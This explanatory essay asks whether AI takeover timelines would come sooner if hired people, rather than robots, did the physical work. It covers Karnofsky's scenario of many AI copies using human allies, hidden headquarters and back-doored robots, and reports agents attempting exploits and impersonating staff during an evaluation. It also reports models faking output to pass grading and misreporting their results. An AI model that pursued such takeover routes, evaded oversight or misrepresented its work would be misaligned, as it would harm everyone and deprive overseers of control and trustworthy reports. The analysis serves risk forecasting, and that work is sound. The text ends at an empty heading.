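# How AI takeover timelines change if people do the physical work

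## What a takeover timeline measures, and the three milestones it may wait for

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems with goals people would reject come to make the most important decisions about the future. A takeover timeline estimates when AI systems could take over if they tried. To make that estimate, forecasters have to identify something the systems cannot yet do, and they disagree about what it is.

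Suppose an AI system can plan a project, write letters and software, and pay invoices, but cannot lift a box. If it were trying to take over the world, it might wait for robots, or for science advanced enough to yield weapons that nobody can defend against. Or it might not need to wait, because people do physical work for money and often take jobs from employers they have never met.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields but has no body. He thinks they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to. He considers their lack of a body the best counterargument. He replies that the models could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research, or build a fleet of robots. He also doubts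 that physical presence is needed at all, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He mentions paid or manipulated human workers only in a one-sentence footnote. That footnote may deserve more weight than the main text, because if people can do the physical work, forecasters who count robots may be measuring the wrong thing.

### What would count as a takeover

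"Takeover" covers outcomes that require very different things of AI systems. The mildest is control over people, meaning that AI systems can use pay, persuasion, deception or threats to get people to do what they otherwise would not. Control that survives human resistance is harder, because it has to hold after people notice and try to cut the power, arrest the people helping the AI systems or build a rival system. Holden Karnofsky uses roughly this standard in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, where "defeat" means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

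Surviving human extinction would require even more of AI systems, since they would have to keep power stations and chip factories running without people. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls AI systems that could do this self-sufficient. She thinks it plausible that AI systems could robustly control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

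In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, says his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tested it against nuclear war, disease and climate change. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The team could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change, though it judged both immensely hard to carry out. An AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. Hired people could meet much of the first three requirements, but by definition they cannot meet the fourth.

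In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what would happen to people if AI systems acquired great power. He distinguishes three outcomes: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. Powerful AI systems wouldn't necessarily cause any of these. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and influence, but everyone else benefits too. An argument for disempowerment therefore has to give a further reason. AI systems might gain by controlling people, either for their labour or to stop them interfering, or they might take resources that people need to live.

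The further step requires stronger assumptions as the outcome gets worse. An AI system with a modest, short-term goal has little reason to direct the whole of civilisation or to take what people need to live. Bales's argument reaches radical disempowerment only if AI systems have long-term goals of vast scope and enough power to seize nearly everything in pursuit of them. He considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative.

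Bales's discussion of human labour is the part most relevant to the lifting problem. He argues that control over people is useful only to AI systems in what he calls a Goldilocks zone. These systems are strong enough to gain power over people, but not so strong that they can do everything themselves and have little to gain from human work or fear from human anger. He grants that the zone might not exist, because any system able to overpower people might no longer need them. But he adds in a footnote that uneven abilities would have the same effect. A system could be strong in the ways that let it seize power and weak in others, so that it still benefits from human labour. An AI that is excellent at computer work but has no hands fits that description closely.

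Bales also doubts that force would be the best way to get the labour. Force invites retaliation, and people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, perhaps in alliance with rival ones. Trade often has fewer drawbacks. Hiring people makes human labour easier to get, since an AI system needs only money, but also less dependable, because employees can resign, talk to the police or take a better offer. Hired workers would therefore do more to help an AI system gain control over people than to help it gain control that survives their resistance.

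Some routes to takeover need hardly any new physical capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" to cover both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. If governments and companies gradually hand over decisions to AI systems, the people who drive lorries and mend power lines will keep doing the same work, but their instructions will come from AI systems.

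Takeover scenarios also differ in whether AI abilities grow over months or years, whether one system or many take over, how the systems acquire their unwanted goals, and what makes the outcome irreversible. These differences affect how much an AI needs people to do physical work, and speed matters most. In a slow scenario, robots have time to spread, and AI systems may already run factories and vehicles before they act against anyone. In a sudden one, the AI has to act in a world with many people and few capable robots.

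### The three candidate milestones

An enabling milestone is the capability that makes a takeover possible in a given argument. The least demanding candidate is the competent remote worker, an AI that can do nearly any job a skilled person could do from a computer, over weeks and without close help. The idea is familiar outside AI safety; the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, notes in a discussion of AI and jobs that some researchers predict "drop-in remote workers". The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, considers a similar milestone, an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. The bodiless model that Amodei describes is much more capable, since it has to outdo the best people in most fields. It too works through text, audio, video, a keyboard and the internet, which are enough to order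 materials and give people directions.

General-purpose robots are machines that can do most manual tasks a person can do, in places built for people. They are the milestone for anyone who thinks that a takeover requires physical work and that human workers would not be adequate for it. There is a real case for this view, because human workers can quit or wonder what the parts they handle are for, and robots would not. A few excellent robots would not be enough to run a power grid, so a forecast based on this milestone has to allow for years of manufacturing after the first good design.

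Superhuman science means research ability well beyond the best human experts, including the ability to turn results into working technology. Arguments that rest on it usually involve a novel weapon; Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to take over the Earth with nanotechnology. Alexander distinguishes two grades of it. His median guess is that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will arrive four years after the 90%-of-jobs AI. For AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year, his median gap is ten years. The higher grade assumes that the AI has independent control of resources like labs and factories. Labs and factories need physical work, and a weapon has to be built as well as designed, so the science milestone includes a physical requirement, which human helpers might meet too.

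### Routes and requirements

Engineers have long used fault trees for problems like this, such as studying the safety of nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works down through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events where any one is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016) drew such a tree for AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, with six conditions that must all hold before a catastrophe occurs. They did not assign probabilities because many of the parameters were too uncertain. According to the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analysts of catastrophic AI risk still typically convey their uncertainty through narrative and multiple scenarios, and seldom through explicit probabilities.

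Put dates in place of the events and the gates become simple arithmetic. Call a set of capabilities that would together suffice for a takeover a route. A route opens when the last of its requirements arrives, and takeover becomes possible when the first route opens. If *t* is the date at which a requirement arrives, then the takeover date *T* is

*T* = the minimum, over all routes, of (the maximum *t* among that route's requirements).

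The last requirement to be met on a route is its binding requirement. It sets the route's date, so meeting any other requirement sooner doesn't change that date.

Now suppose one route to takeover needs a competent remote worker and robots, and another needs a competent remote worker and enough human helpers. "Enough" means enough people with the right skills, working for long enough before anyone stops them, so this requirement can have its own date even though the people already exist. All dates in the table are invented.

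| Case | Remote worker | Robots | Enough helpers | Robot route opens | Helper route opens | Takeover possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 2040 | 2031 | 2040 | 2031 | 2031, was 2040 |
| B | 2038 | 2035 | 2031 | 2038 | 2038 | 2038, unchanged |
| C | 2030 | 2034 | 2036 | 2034 | 2036 | 2034, unchanged |

In case A, robots are the last requirement to be met, and people can do their work nine years earlier. In case B, the last requirement is the remote worker, so using people instead of robots doesn't change the date. In case C, robots arrive before an AI could assemble enough willing people, so the route that uses people opens too late to change the date. Adding this route never makes the date later, because the date depends on whichever route opens first. But if both routes also needed a weapon that only superhuman science could supply, and that science arrived in 2045, the date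 would be 2045 in all three cases, with or without human helpers.

Real forecasts are probability distributions, so it is a mistake to put their medians straight into the formula. Suppose a route has two independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. The chance that both have arrived by then is 25%, so the route's median date is later than either requirement's. Alternative routes make the overall median earlier. If two independent routes each have a 50% chance of being open by 2035, the chance that at least one is open by then is 75%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because competent remote workers could do robotics research, which would make the robots' arrival date depend on theirs.

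The rule that an extra route never delays anything also assumes that the other dates don't change, but they might. If people learned that AI systems were hiring workers for their own purposes, governments might police payments and companies might restrict what their models can access. Some of those measures would also obstruct the robot route.

### Possible, likely and deployed

This formula gives a date when a takeover attempt could succeed, but it does not predict whether anything would make the attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three factors needed for a loss of control: AI systems with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and deployment in settings that give them the opportunity. A takeover timeline is mainly about the first factor, capability. The report found early signs of the relevant capabilities in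 current systems, but at levels too low to enable a loss of control. The Singapore document repeated that judgement in August 2026.

Alexander estimates propensity separately. He defines a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity, and gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross it will want to do so. He would raise this to 50% if companies took only the care that ordinary commercial incentives call for. Part of his optimism rests on AI systems becoming good enough to solve the problem of giving AI safe goals before any AI reaches the point of no return. A faster route to takeover would leave less time for that, so it could also raise the chance that the first AIs to cross that point want to eliminate humanity.

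Deployment adds a further delay for some purposes. Alexander gives a 50% chance that the gap between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them will be less than ten years, and only a 25% chance that it will be less than three. Most causes of this delay, such as regulation and the work of fitting AI into existing firms, apply to employers adopting AI. To hire people, an AI system needs money, accounts, computing power and some freedom from supervision, which it could conceivably have while most offices were still running trials. Wide deployment would, however, help it a great deal in keeping control after a takeover.

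Alexander's own median guess for the gap between the 90%-of-jobs AI and the point of no return is ten years. He supposes that an AI would probably need either superhuman ability and wide diffusion, or even greater ability and an unknown amount of diffusion. He doesn't name robots as a requirement, so on his reasoning, substituting people for robots might move the date very little, as in case B. He allows one shortcut, an AI so persuasive that it convinces people not to stop it.

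Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that forecasters should predict when people trying to reduce the risk will lose most of their ability to do so, which may happen years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but it has made public debate so factional that no government will take the danger seriously. By that measure, it could be too late to do much about the risk before any of the three milestones is reached.

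## Karnofsky's 2022 argument that remote workers in large numbers are enough

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without being far more intelligent than any person. The usual argument for AI takeover starts with an AI that is. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a system that improves its own design, breaks into computers around the world, manipulates people and invents cheap weapons that no army can stop. Karnofsky doesn't rely on any of this. His essay on Cold Takes assumes an AI with roughly human abilities and no body, which "can do anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". He leaves aside whether such systems would want to overthrow humanity and asks what would happen if they tried. He thinks they would be dangerous because there would be so many of them.

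### Where the several hundred million copies come from

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has just trained one has access to enough hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates how many by dividing the computation used in training by the computation each copy needs. He assumes that training takes 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs) and that one copy working at human speed needs 10^14 FLOP per second.

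10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used in training would thus be enough for about 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies working for a year each. If training took six months, the same chips could run about 600 million copies for the next six months.

Karnofsky writes that this population is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion. The last comparison understates his case, because a copy that runs all week works 168 hours to a full-time employee's 40. At that rate, 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

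Both inputs draw on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which used the human brain as a guide to how much computing power a transformative AI would need. Karnofsky assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036. He also assumes the AI arrives that year, a date he describes as "on the soonish side". If running the AI instead takes the central estimate of about 10^15 FLOP per second and his training figure stays the same, the AI population falls to 30 million. But he thinks using central estimates throughout would make it larger, because an AI that is harder to train would arrive later and leave more hardware available when training ends.

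The computing power needed to run the AI is the less certain of the two numbers. Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker, published a report on the brain's computing power with a median guess, for one type of brain model, of also about 10^15 FLOP per second. According to the report, this figure is not uniquely equivalent to the brain, and neuroscientists have no consensus.

When the Cold Takes essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked what would happen if a developer spent its whole budget on training and had no money left to run the model. Karnofsky answered that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had worked. If they didn't, he said, cheaper computing would soon let somebody afford both the training and the running.

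### What present hardware could run

Researchers can now estimate the number of AI workers from existing hardware. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute would use about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take people an hour, and at that rate OpenAI's output would equal the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. The estimate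 of 7 million combines the two methods.

Epoch also tried a calculation closer to Karnofsky's, estimating that OpenAI could use about 10^25 FLOP a day to run models. That supports only about 100,000 workers at 10^15 FLOP per second each, or about 1.2 million at Karnofsky's 10^14. His figure for compute per worker looks too high, if anything. His population is larger because he assumes much more hardware. His 10^30 FLOP is about 270 times what OpenAI could have used to run models in a year at that rate.

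Hardware is growing quickly, though. OpenAI's total computing power rose during 2025 from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) to 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Worldwide estimates are rougher. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates 6.8 million AI workers for the entire world in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with 7 million for OpenAI alone. The post assumes that each worker produces 100 tokens a second throughout a 40-hour week, and that commercial services keep half their capacity spare for busy periods. Epoch AI estimates that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second. That is enough for 5 million to 200 million agents at 100 tokens a second each, so the blog's figure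 is near the bottom of the plausible range.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project how many AI agents could run at once. They start from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives their result as 33–171 million agents on the memory shipped through 2027, using the most capable current models. Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the number of agents would rise to about 1.9 billion. These projections depend on companies building the data centres on time.

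The 2025 *Compute Forecast* behind the scenario AI 2027 also gave a high estimate. It projected that one leading company would be running about a million AI copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. That is as many hours of thinking as 50 million copies would do at human speed.

A population within a factor of ten of Karnofsky's could therefore exist around 2028, eight years before his date, though many companies and their customers would share it. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures how much agent work the world's AI chips can support. If that capacity kept growing 4.6× a year, a tenfold shortfall would close in about eighteen months.

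These agents are not yet competent remote workers. Epoch's 2025 count applies only to tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the two that top its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee. Karnofsky imagined one capable AI arriving first and multiplying afterwards. It now looks more likely that the hardware for a huge population will already be in place when the capable AI arrives. In that case the date will depend on how good each copy is rather than on how many can run.

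### What the human allies do

A population of AIs running on a company's servers is vulnerable because people can attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the machines. Karnofsky's answer in Cold Takes is an "AI headquarters", property controlled by AI systems where they can safely run servers and factories, do research, make plans and build military equipment.

Human allies could rent servers and acquire property for the AI systems. Because people would officially own the headquarters, the authorities might find it very hard to recognise what it was. Some allies might not know whom they were working for, while others might act under threat or because they believed a promise of good treatment once AI systems were in charge. Karnofsky doesn't think allies are needed for everything, since customers can rent server time without turning up in person, and an AI could sign a contract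 digitally and wire the payment. A human owner would help most with land and buildings.

How much human allies matter depends on how widely people have deployed AI. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies use AI systems throughout the economy, perhaps to operate vehicles, robots and military drones, and the systems behave well until they have a chance to act together. Allies are then one of several options for the AIs. In his other scenario, people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a small part of the world's computing power. He borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe this situation. A single AI that escaped could make a few copies of itself, find a few allies and earn money to rent more servers, until its allies were running a huge number of AIs. This plan depends entirely on people, at a time when few robots might exist.

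Even so, people don't win the conflict for the AI systems in either scenario. Karnofsky lists three ways the conflict might end, which could be combined: the AI systems build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, they get into enough computer systems to disable or control most other people's equipment, or they develop extremely powerful weapons. The first needs factories, and he expects AI systems to set up manufacturing robots to supply them. The third needs laboratories and probably better science. Only the second is mainly computer work. It would not be "defeat" in his sense, because people whose equipment has stopped working could still walk into a data centre.

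Karnofsky's route to takeover requires three things in order: competent AI remote workers, a secure base and a means of force. Human helpers can supply the base before robots are available, so the AI systems can start earlier. Helpers may also speed up the last stage, since Karnofsky suggests people could help manufacture robots with back doors that let AI systems take control. But the AI systems can't complete the takeover until the robots or weapons exist, and he doesn't estimate how long that would take.

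### Do numbers make up for bodies?

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming and should find a population of bodiless AIs alarming for the same reason.

The analogy works well for software, finance and persuasion, which can be done over the internet, but less well for physical work. The people on the other planet could plan a factory in an afternoon, but they would have to wait for builders on Earth, and another hundred million planners would not make the builders any faster. Progress would depend on whether they could hire enough people. Karnofsky never says how many human helpers his scenario needs, although that number matters more for a forecast than the number of remote workers.

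Adding more copies also brings diminishing returns in making money and doing research, which are supposed to support everything else. Karnofsky expects each copy to have skills like those of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or quantitative trader, and supposes that together they might create a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. But hundreds of millions of traders would be competing for the same profitable trades. Li and Bye raise a similar doubt about the commercial build-out, which could leave a glut of agents if demand for their work grows too slowly. Still, a headquarters would cost a tiny fraction of the world economy, so AI systems could afford one even if they earned far less than Karnofsky imagines.

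The problem may be worse for research. The economist Phil Trammell points out that doubling all the inputs to ordinary production at least doubles output, because the same things can be done twice. He argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because a second copy of the same blueprint is worth very little. Copies of a single model might be especially prone to having the same idea, so three hundred million of them might do no better than a much smaller research staff whose members thought differently. Experiments also take time, and people who build scenarios like Karnofsky's may underestimate how much of science and weapons development is waiting for results.

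### Would the copies act together?

The number of AI systems matters only if they work together. Karnofsky assumes they do, and uses this assumption to answer the objection that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check. If AIs everywhere have goals that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate, a balance of power among companies doesn't protect people.

One reader of the Cold Takes essay suggested that even a small difference in goals might break up cooperation between two powerful systems, and that fierce competition among AIs at an early stage could give people time to react. Another asked why AIs built for different purposes wouldn't end up with goals as varied as people's. Karnofsky told the first reader that the question was outside the essay's scope and that he saw no clear answer. He thought that if developers made all the AIs by very similar processes, there was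 at least a reasonably high chance that the AIs would share many goals or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people.

His reply is more convincing for copies of one model than for models from different companies. Copies have the same training and presumably similar dispositions, although different instructions could still set them against each other. This difference greatly affects how many AIs might join a takeover attempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If only one developer's models attempted a takeover, most of the world's AI population would not be involved, and people could use some of it to defend themselves.

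### Can people switch them off?

Karnofsky gives several reasons to think the headquarters could solve the shutdown problem. The AI systems could divide themselves among many sites. A headquarters might acquire enough allies and destructive power that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. People who shut down their own AIs would also lose the use of their servers and robots, while the headquarters could keep using its own.

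Karnofsky says that a "relatively modest amount of property" could house a huge population of AI systems. As a rough check, Epoch AI's 2025 figures put seven million AI workers on about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 15 workers per chip, so a million would need nearly 70,000 chips. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw close to 50 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site that used this much power would be a large industrial one, and the electricity company would certainly know about it. A much smaller population would need much less space, but the AI systems would then lose the advantage of numbers.

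This check may soon be out of date. Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the hardware needed fell as fast, a million workers of the same ability would fit on some 5,000 chips a year later. Epoch's confidence interval is also wide enough to move the answer by more than a factor of ten either way. So Karnofsky's claim was doubtful on 2025 hardware but may well become true.

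Starting early also gives people more time to find and close the AI systems' headquarters. The headquarters can't deter an attack until it has robots or weapons, and before then its only protection is that nobody has noticed it. If the AI systems start with hired people because robots are scarce, they have to stay unnoticed for longer while they wait for the robots or weapons.

People might not use that time. Karnofsky expects warning signs, including scattered cases of AIs caught stealing, lying or exploiting security flaws, but doubts that these would stop the world from using AI. Epoch AI reported a similar case from October 2026, in which AI agents attempted exploits on its website and impersonated its staff during an outside organisation's alignment evaluation. The agents accessed no private data. Karnofsky compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people can start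 fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. A reader replied that this should apply to humanity too, because almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so people would have a stronger common interest in resisting it than the parties to most civil wars have. The reader did not think this a strong objection, given humanity's record on global problems.

### Winning over large groups of people

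Another objection is that persuading people on a large scale is much harder than Karnofsky assumes. Napoleon and Genghis Khan got vast numbers of people to obey them through personal presence, a gift for leadership and a record of victories more than through cleverness, and it is unclear how an AI that communicates by text or video would inspire the same loyalty. It could use a human leader as its public face, but it would then depend on that person. Bribes and threats are poor substitutes for loyalty, and governments could freeze the AI's money or blockade any territory it held. Even Vladimir Putin, with a state and an army, has had trouble imposing his will on neighbouring countries. An AI trained for research or office work also may not be good at managing people, since many intelligent humans aren't.

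The last point has held up least well. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then let the public talk to them. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. An AI that still lacked social skills would hardly count as a competent remote worker, because so many remote jobs consist of dealing with people. If an AI needed a human figurehead, it might still hold power the way many royal advisers have, although some of them lost everything when the monarch stopped listening.

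A better reply is that the early part of Karnofsky's route needs employees more than followers. A builder doesn't have to admire a client or know what the building is for, and most companies operate without anything like the devotion Napoleon's soldiers felt. A few owners and managers would have to be reliable, but everyone else could be ordinary staff and suppliers working for ordinary pay.

That reply fails once people know what they are part of, because hired staff can leave and the government can tell suppliers to stop delivering. The AI systems would then need either the loyalty that the objection says they can't get, or machines to do the work instead of people.

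## The Remote Labor Index and forecasts of remote work

Karnofsky's argument depends on AI systems that can do whatever a person can do while working from home. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is the most direct measure of how close they are. It tests whether AI agents, systems that use software to work through a task on their own, can complete real freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects, and the best in November 2026 completed 41.3%.

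### How the index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* mostly from work that clients had already paid for. They recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and ended up with 240 projects. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. One project is a 3D model of a set of earbuds, with five animations of their features. Another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633.

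An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work without asking questions. Human graders compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers found that detailed checklists were often inadequate for grading, because work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

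Nearly finished work counts as a failure. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, reports that 45.6% of failures by the agents tested at launch involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too early. Three graders vote on each project and agree about 94% of the time.

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the test's developers tried using an AI judge, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes. They tuned the judge until it matched human graders on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human graders accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge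 has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, and the agents were worst at this kind of work.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the graders had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects, and accepted 35, when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs now both give 15.8%, which matches 38 accepted projects out of 240. Presumably the graders assessed the missing projects once access returned and accepted three more, so 15.8% is the better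 figure.

The newest scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The latest jump comes from a single model, Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. The other recent models scored much lower, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, and Fable 5.1, the previous model in the series, at 17.9%.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. At first, agents had an hour and $30 of computing for each project, and much of the software they needed was missing. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. But these changes can't explain most of the rise. Opus 4.5 scored less than 4% even though the developers had already extended the time limit and added software. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%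 under the July conditions with the $50 budget.

The best score has doubled about every three months. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) warns against projecting this rate forward, since the score would reach its maximum of 100% around March 2027. It is more sensible to extrapolate the odds of success, which rose 27-fold in a little over a year, from 1:39 to about 7:10. If they kept rising at that rate, the best agent would complete 90% of the projects by about August 2027. That date is only a rough guide, because it is based on just the first and last scores and assumes that the remaining projects are like the ones AI has already done. Some may need skills that improve more slowly.

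### Why a high score would not mean a competent remote worker

An agent that reached 90% on the RLI would be an excellent freelancer, but it might still be a poor employee. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded that the tasks in the RLI and two similar tests are too self-contained to show that AI can do whole jobs. In the RLI, the agent receives one set of instructions, with all the information it needs and nothing irrelevant, and hands in one piece of work. Human workers go back and forth with clients to find out what they want, keep several tasks going at once, and have to know their company's policies and plans. Brand and Burnham expect agents with high scores to change office jobs the way coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time delegating and checking it.

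They add that the tidy format is more realistic for freelancing than for office work, because freelancers usually know little about their clients' business. This makes the RLI a better measure of freelancing, but a takeover attempt would look more like running a company than completing a series of commissions.

Epoch's attempt to automate its own work supports their argument. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and judged the results as they would a colleague's work. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That was not enough for Epoch to hand over any of the tasks, because somebody would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

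In one of those mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A person could make the same error, but a competent researcher would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

Hong and colleagues dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. The rest of the work still needs people. Fable 5.2 leads the RLI by a wide margin, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that it fell short too. This suggests that there is a real gap between finishing projects and doing a job.

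The RLI leaves out projects that need direct contact with clients, such as customer service and tutoring, because they are hard to standardise. This is its most important omission for a takeover that depends on human helpers. An AI that uses people in place of robots would have to find them, explain what it wants, notice when they have misunderstood and keep them from leaving. An agent could score 100% on the RLI without being able to do any of this.

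### Why a low score might not be reassuring

The RLI could also understate the AI capabilities that matter for a takeover. Its graders have to be able to see or hear the finished work, so the projects lean towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling. To rent a warehouse, an AI system would instead need to handle contracts, money, software and correspondence, and AI systems mostly score higher on tests closer to that work.

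APEX-Agents, another test that Brand and Burnham reviewed, uses tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. In February 2026 the best model scored 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists a top score of 75.5%, though Mercor has revised the test since February. An AI judge grades the answers, but this is less of a concern than it was for the RLI because the judge only has to check them against a list of specific facts.

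Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test that comes closer to running an organisation. An agent works inside a small simulated company, with customer records, emails and spreadsheets, and handles the kind of request an operations employee would get. The scoring counts only the resulting records, not what the agent says about its work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* uses longer professional workflows. The best agent passed 45.9% of the tasks but earned 77.4% of the available credit. As in Epoch's results, agents got much of the work right more often than they finished it.

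*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on harder specialist problems in fields such as chip design, biology, cybersecurity and finance, and the best model scored 12%. But the test is meant to be hard even for leading models, so a low score is weak evidence of whether an AI could manage suppliers or keep accounts.

| Test | Type of work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents (Mercor) | Banking, law and consulting | 75.5% |
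| AutomationBench (Zapier) | Requests inside a simulated company | 53.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (Snorkel AI) | Long workflows in 55 sub-industries | 45.9% of tasks passed |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, many in design and media | 41.3% |
| GDPx (Kan and colleagues) | Hard specialist problems | 12% |

These percentages are not comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as success. They do show that a single date for "remote work" leaves out a lot of variation among kinds of work. For example, an AI might be able to handle a business's paperwork well before it could replace the business's designer.

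An AI could hire people, such as designers, for the remote work it can't do itself, as well as for physical work. Every project in the RLI is something a person can do for a fee, and Upwork exists to arrange such work. The "nearly any job" part of the milestone is therefore less important. The AI would still have to judge whether the work was good, and the failure of the RLI's AI judge suggests that this is harder than hiring someone.

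Hiring people takes money, and freelancing would not have been a good way for Fable 5 to earn it. If each attempt used the full $150 budget and 15.8% succeeded, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average price of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $360 per accepted project, which would leave a profit if clients put up with the failures. An AI system would presumably earn money from something it was better at, like software.

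### Task length, research speed and reliability

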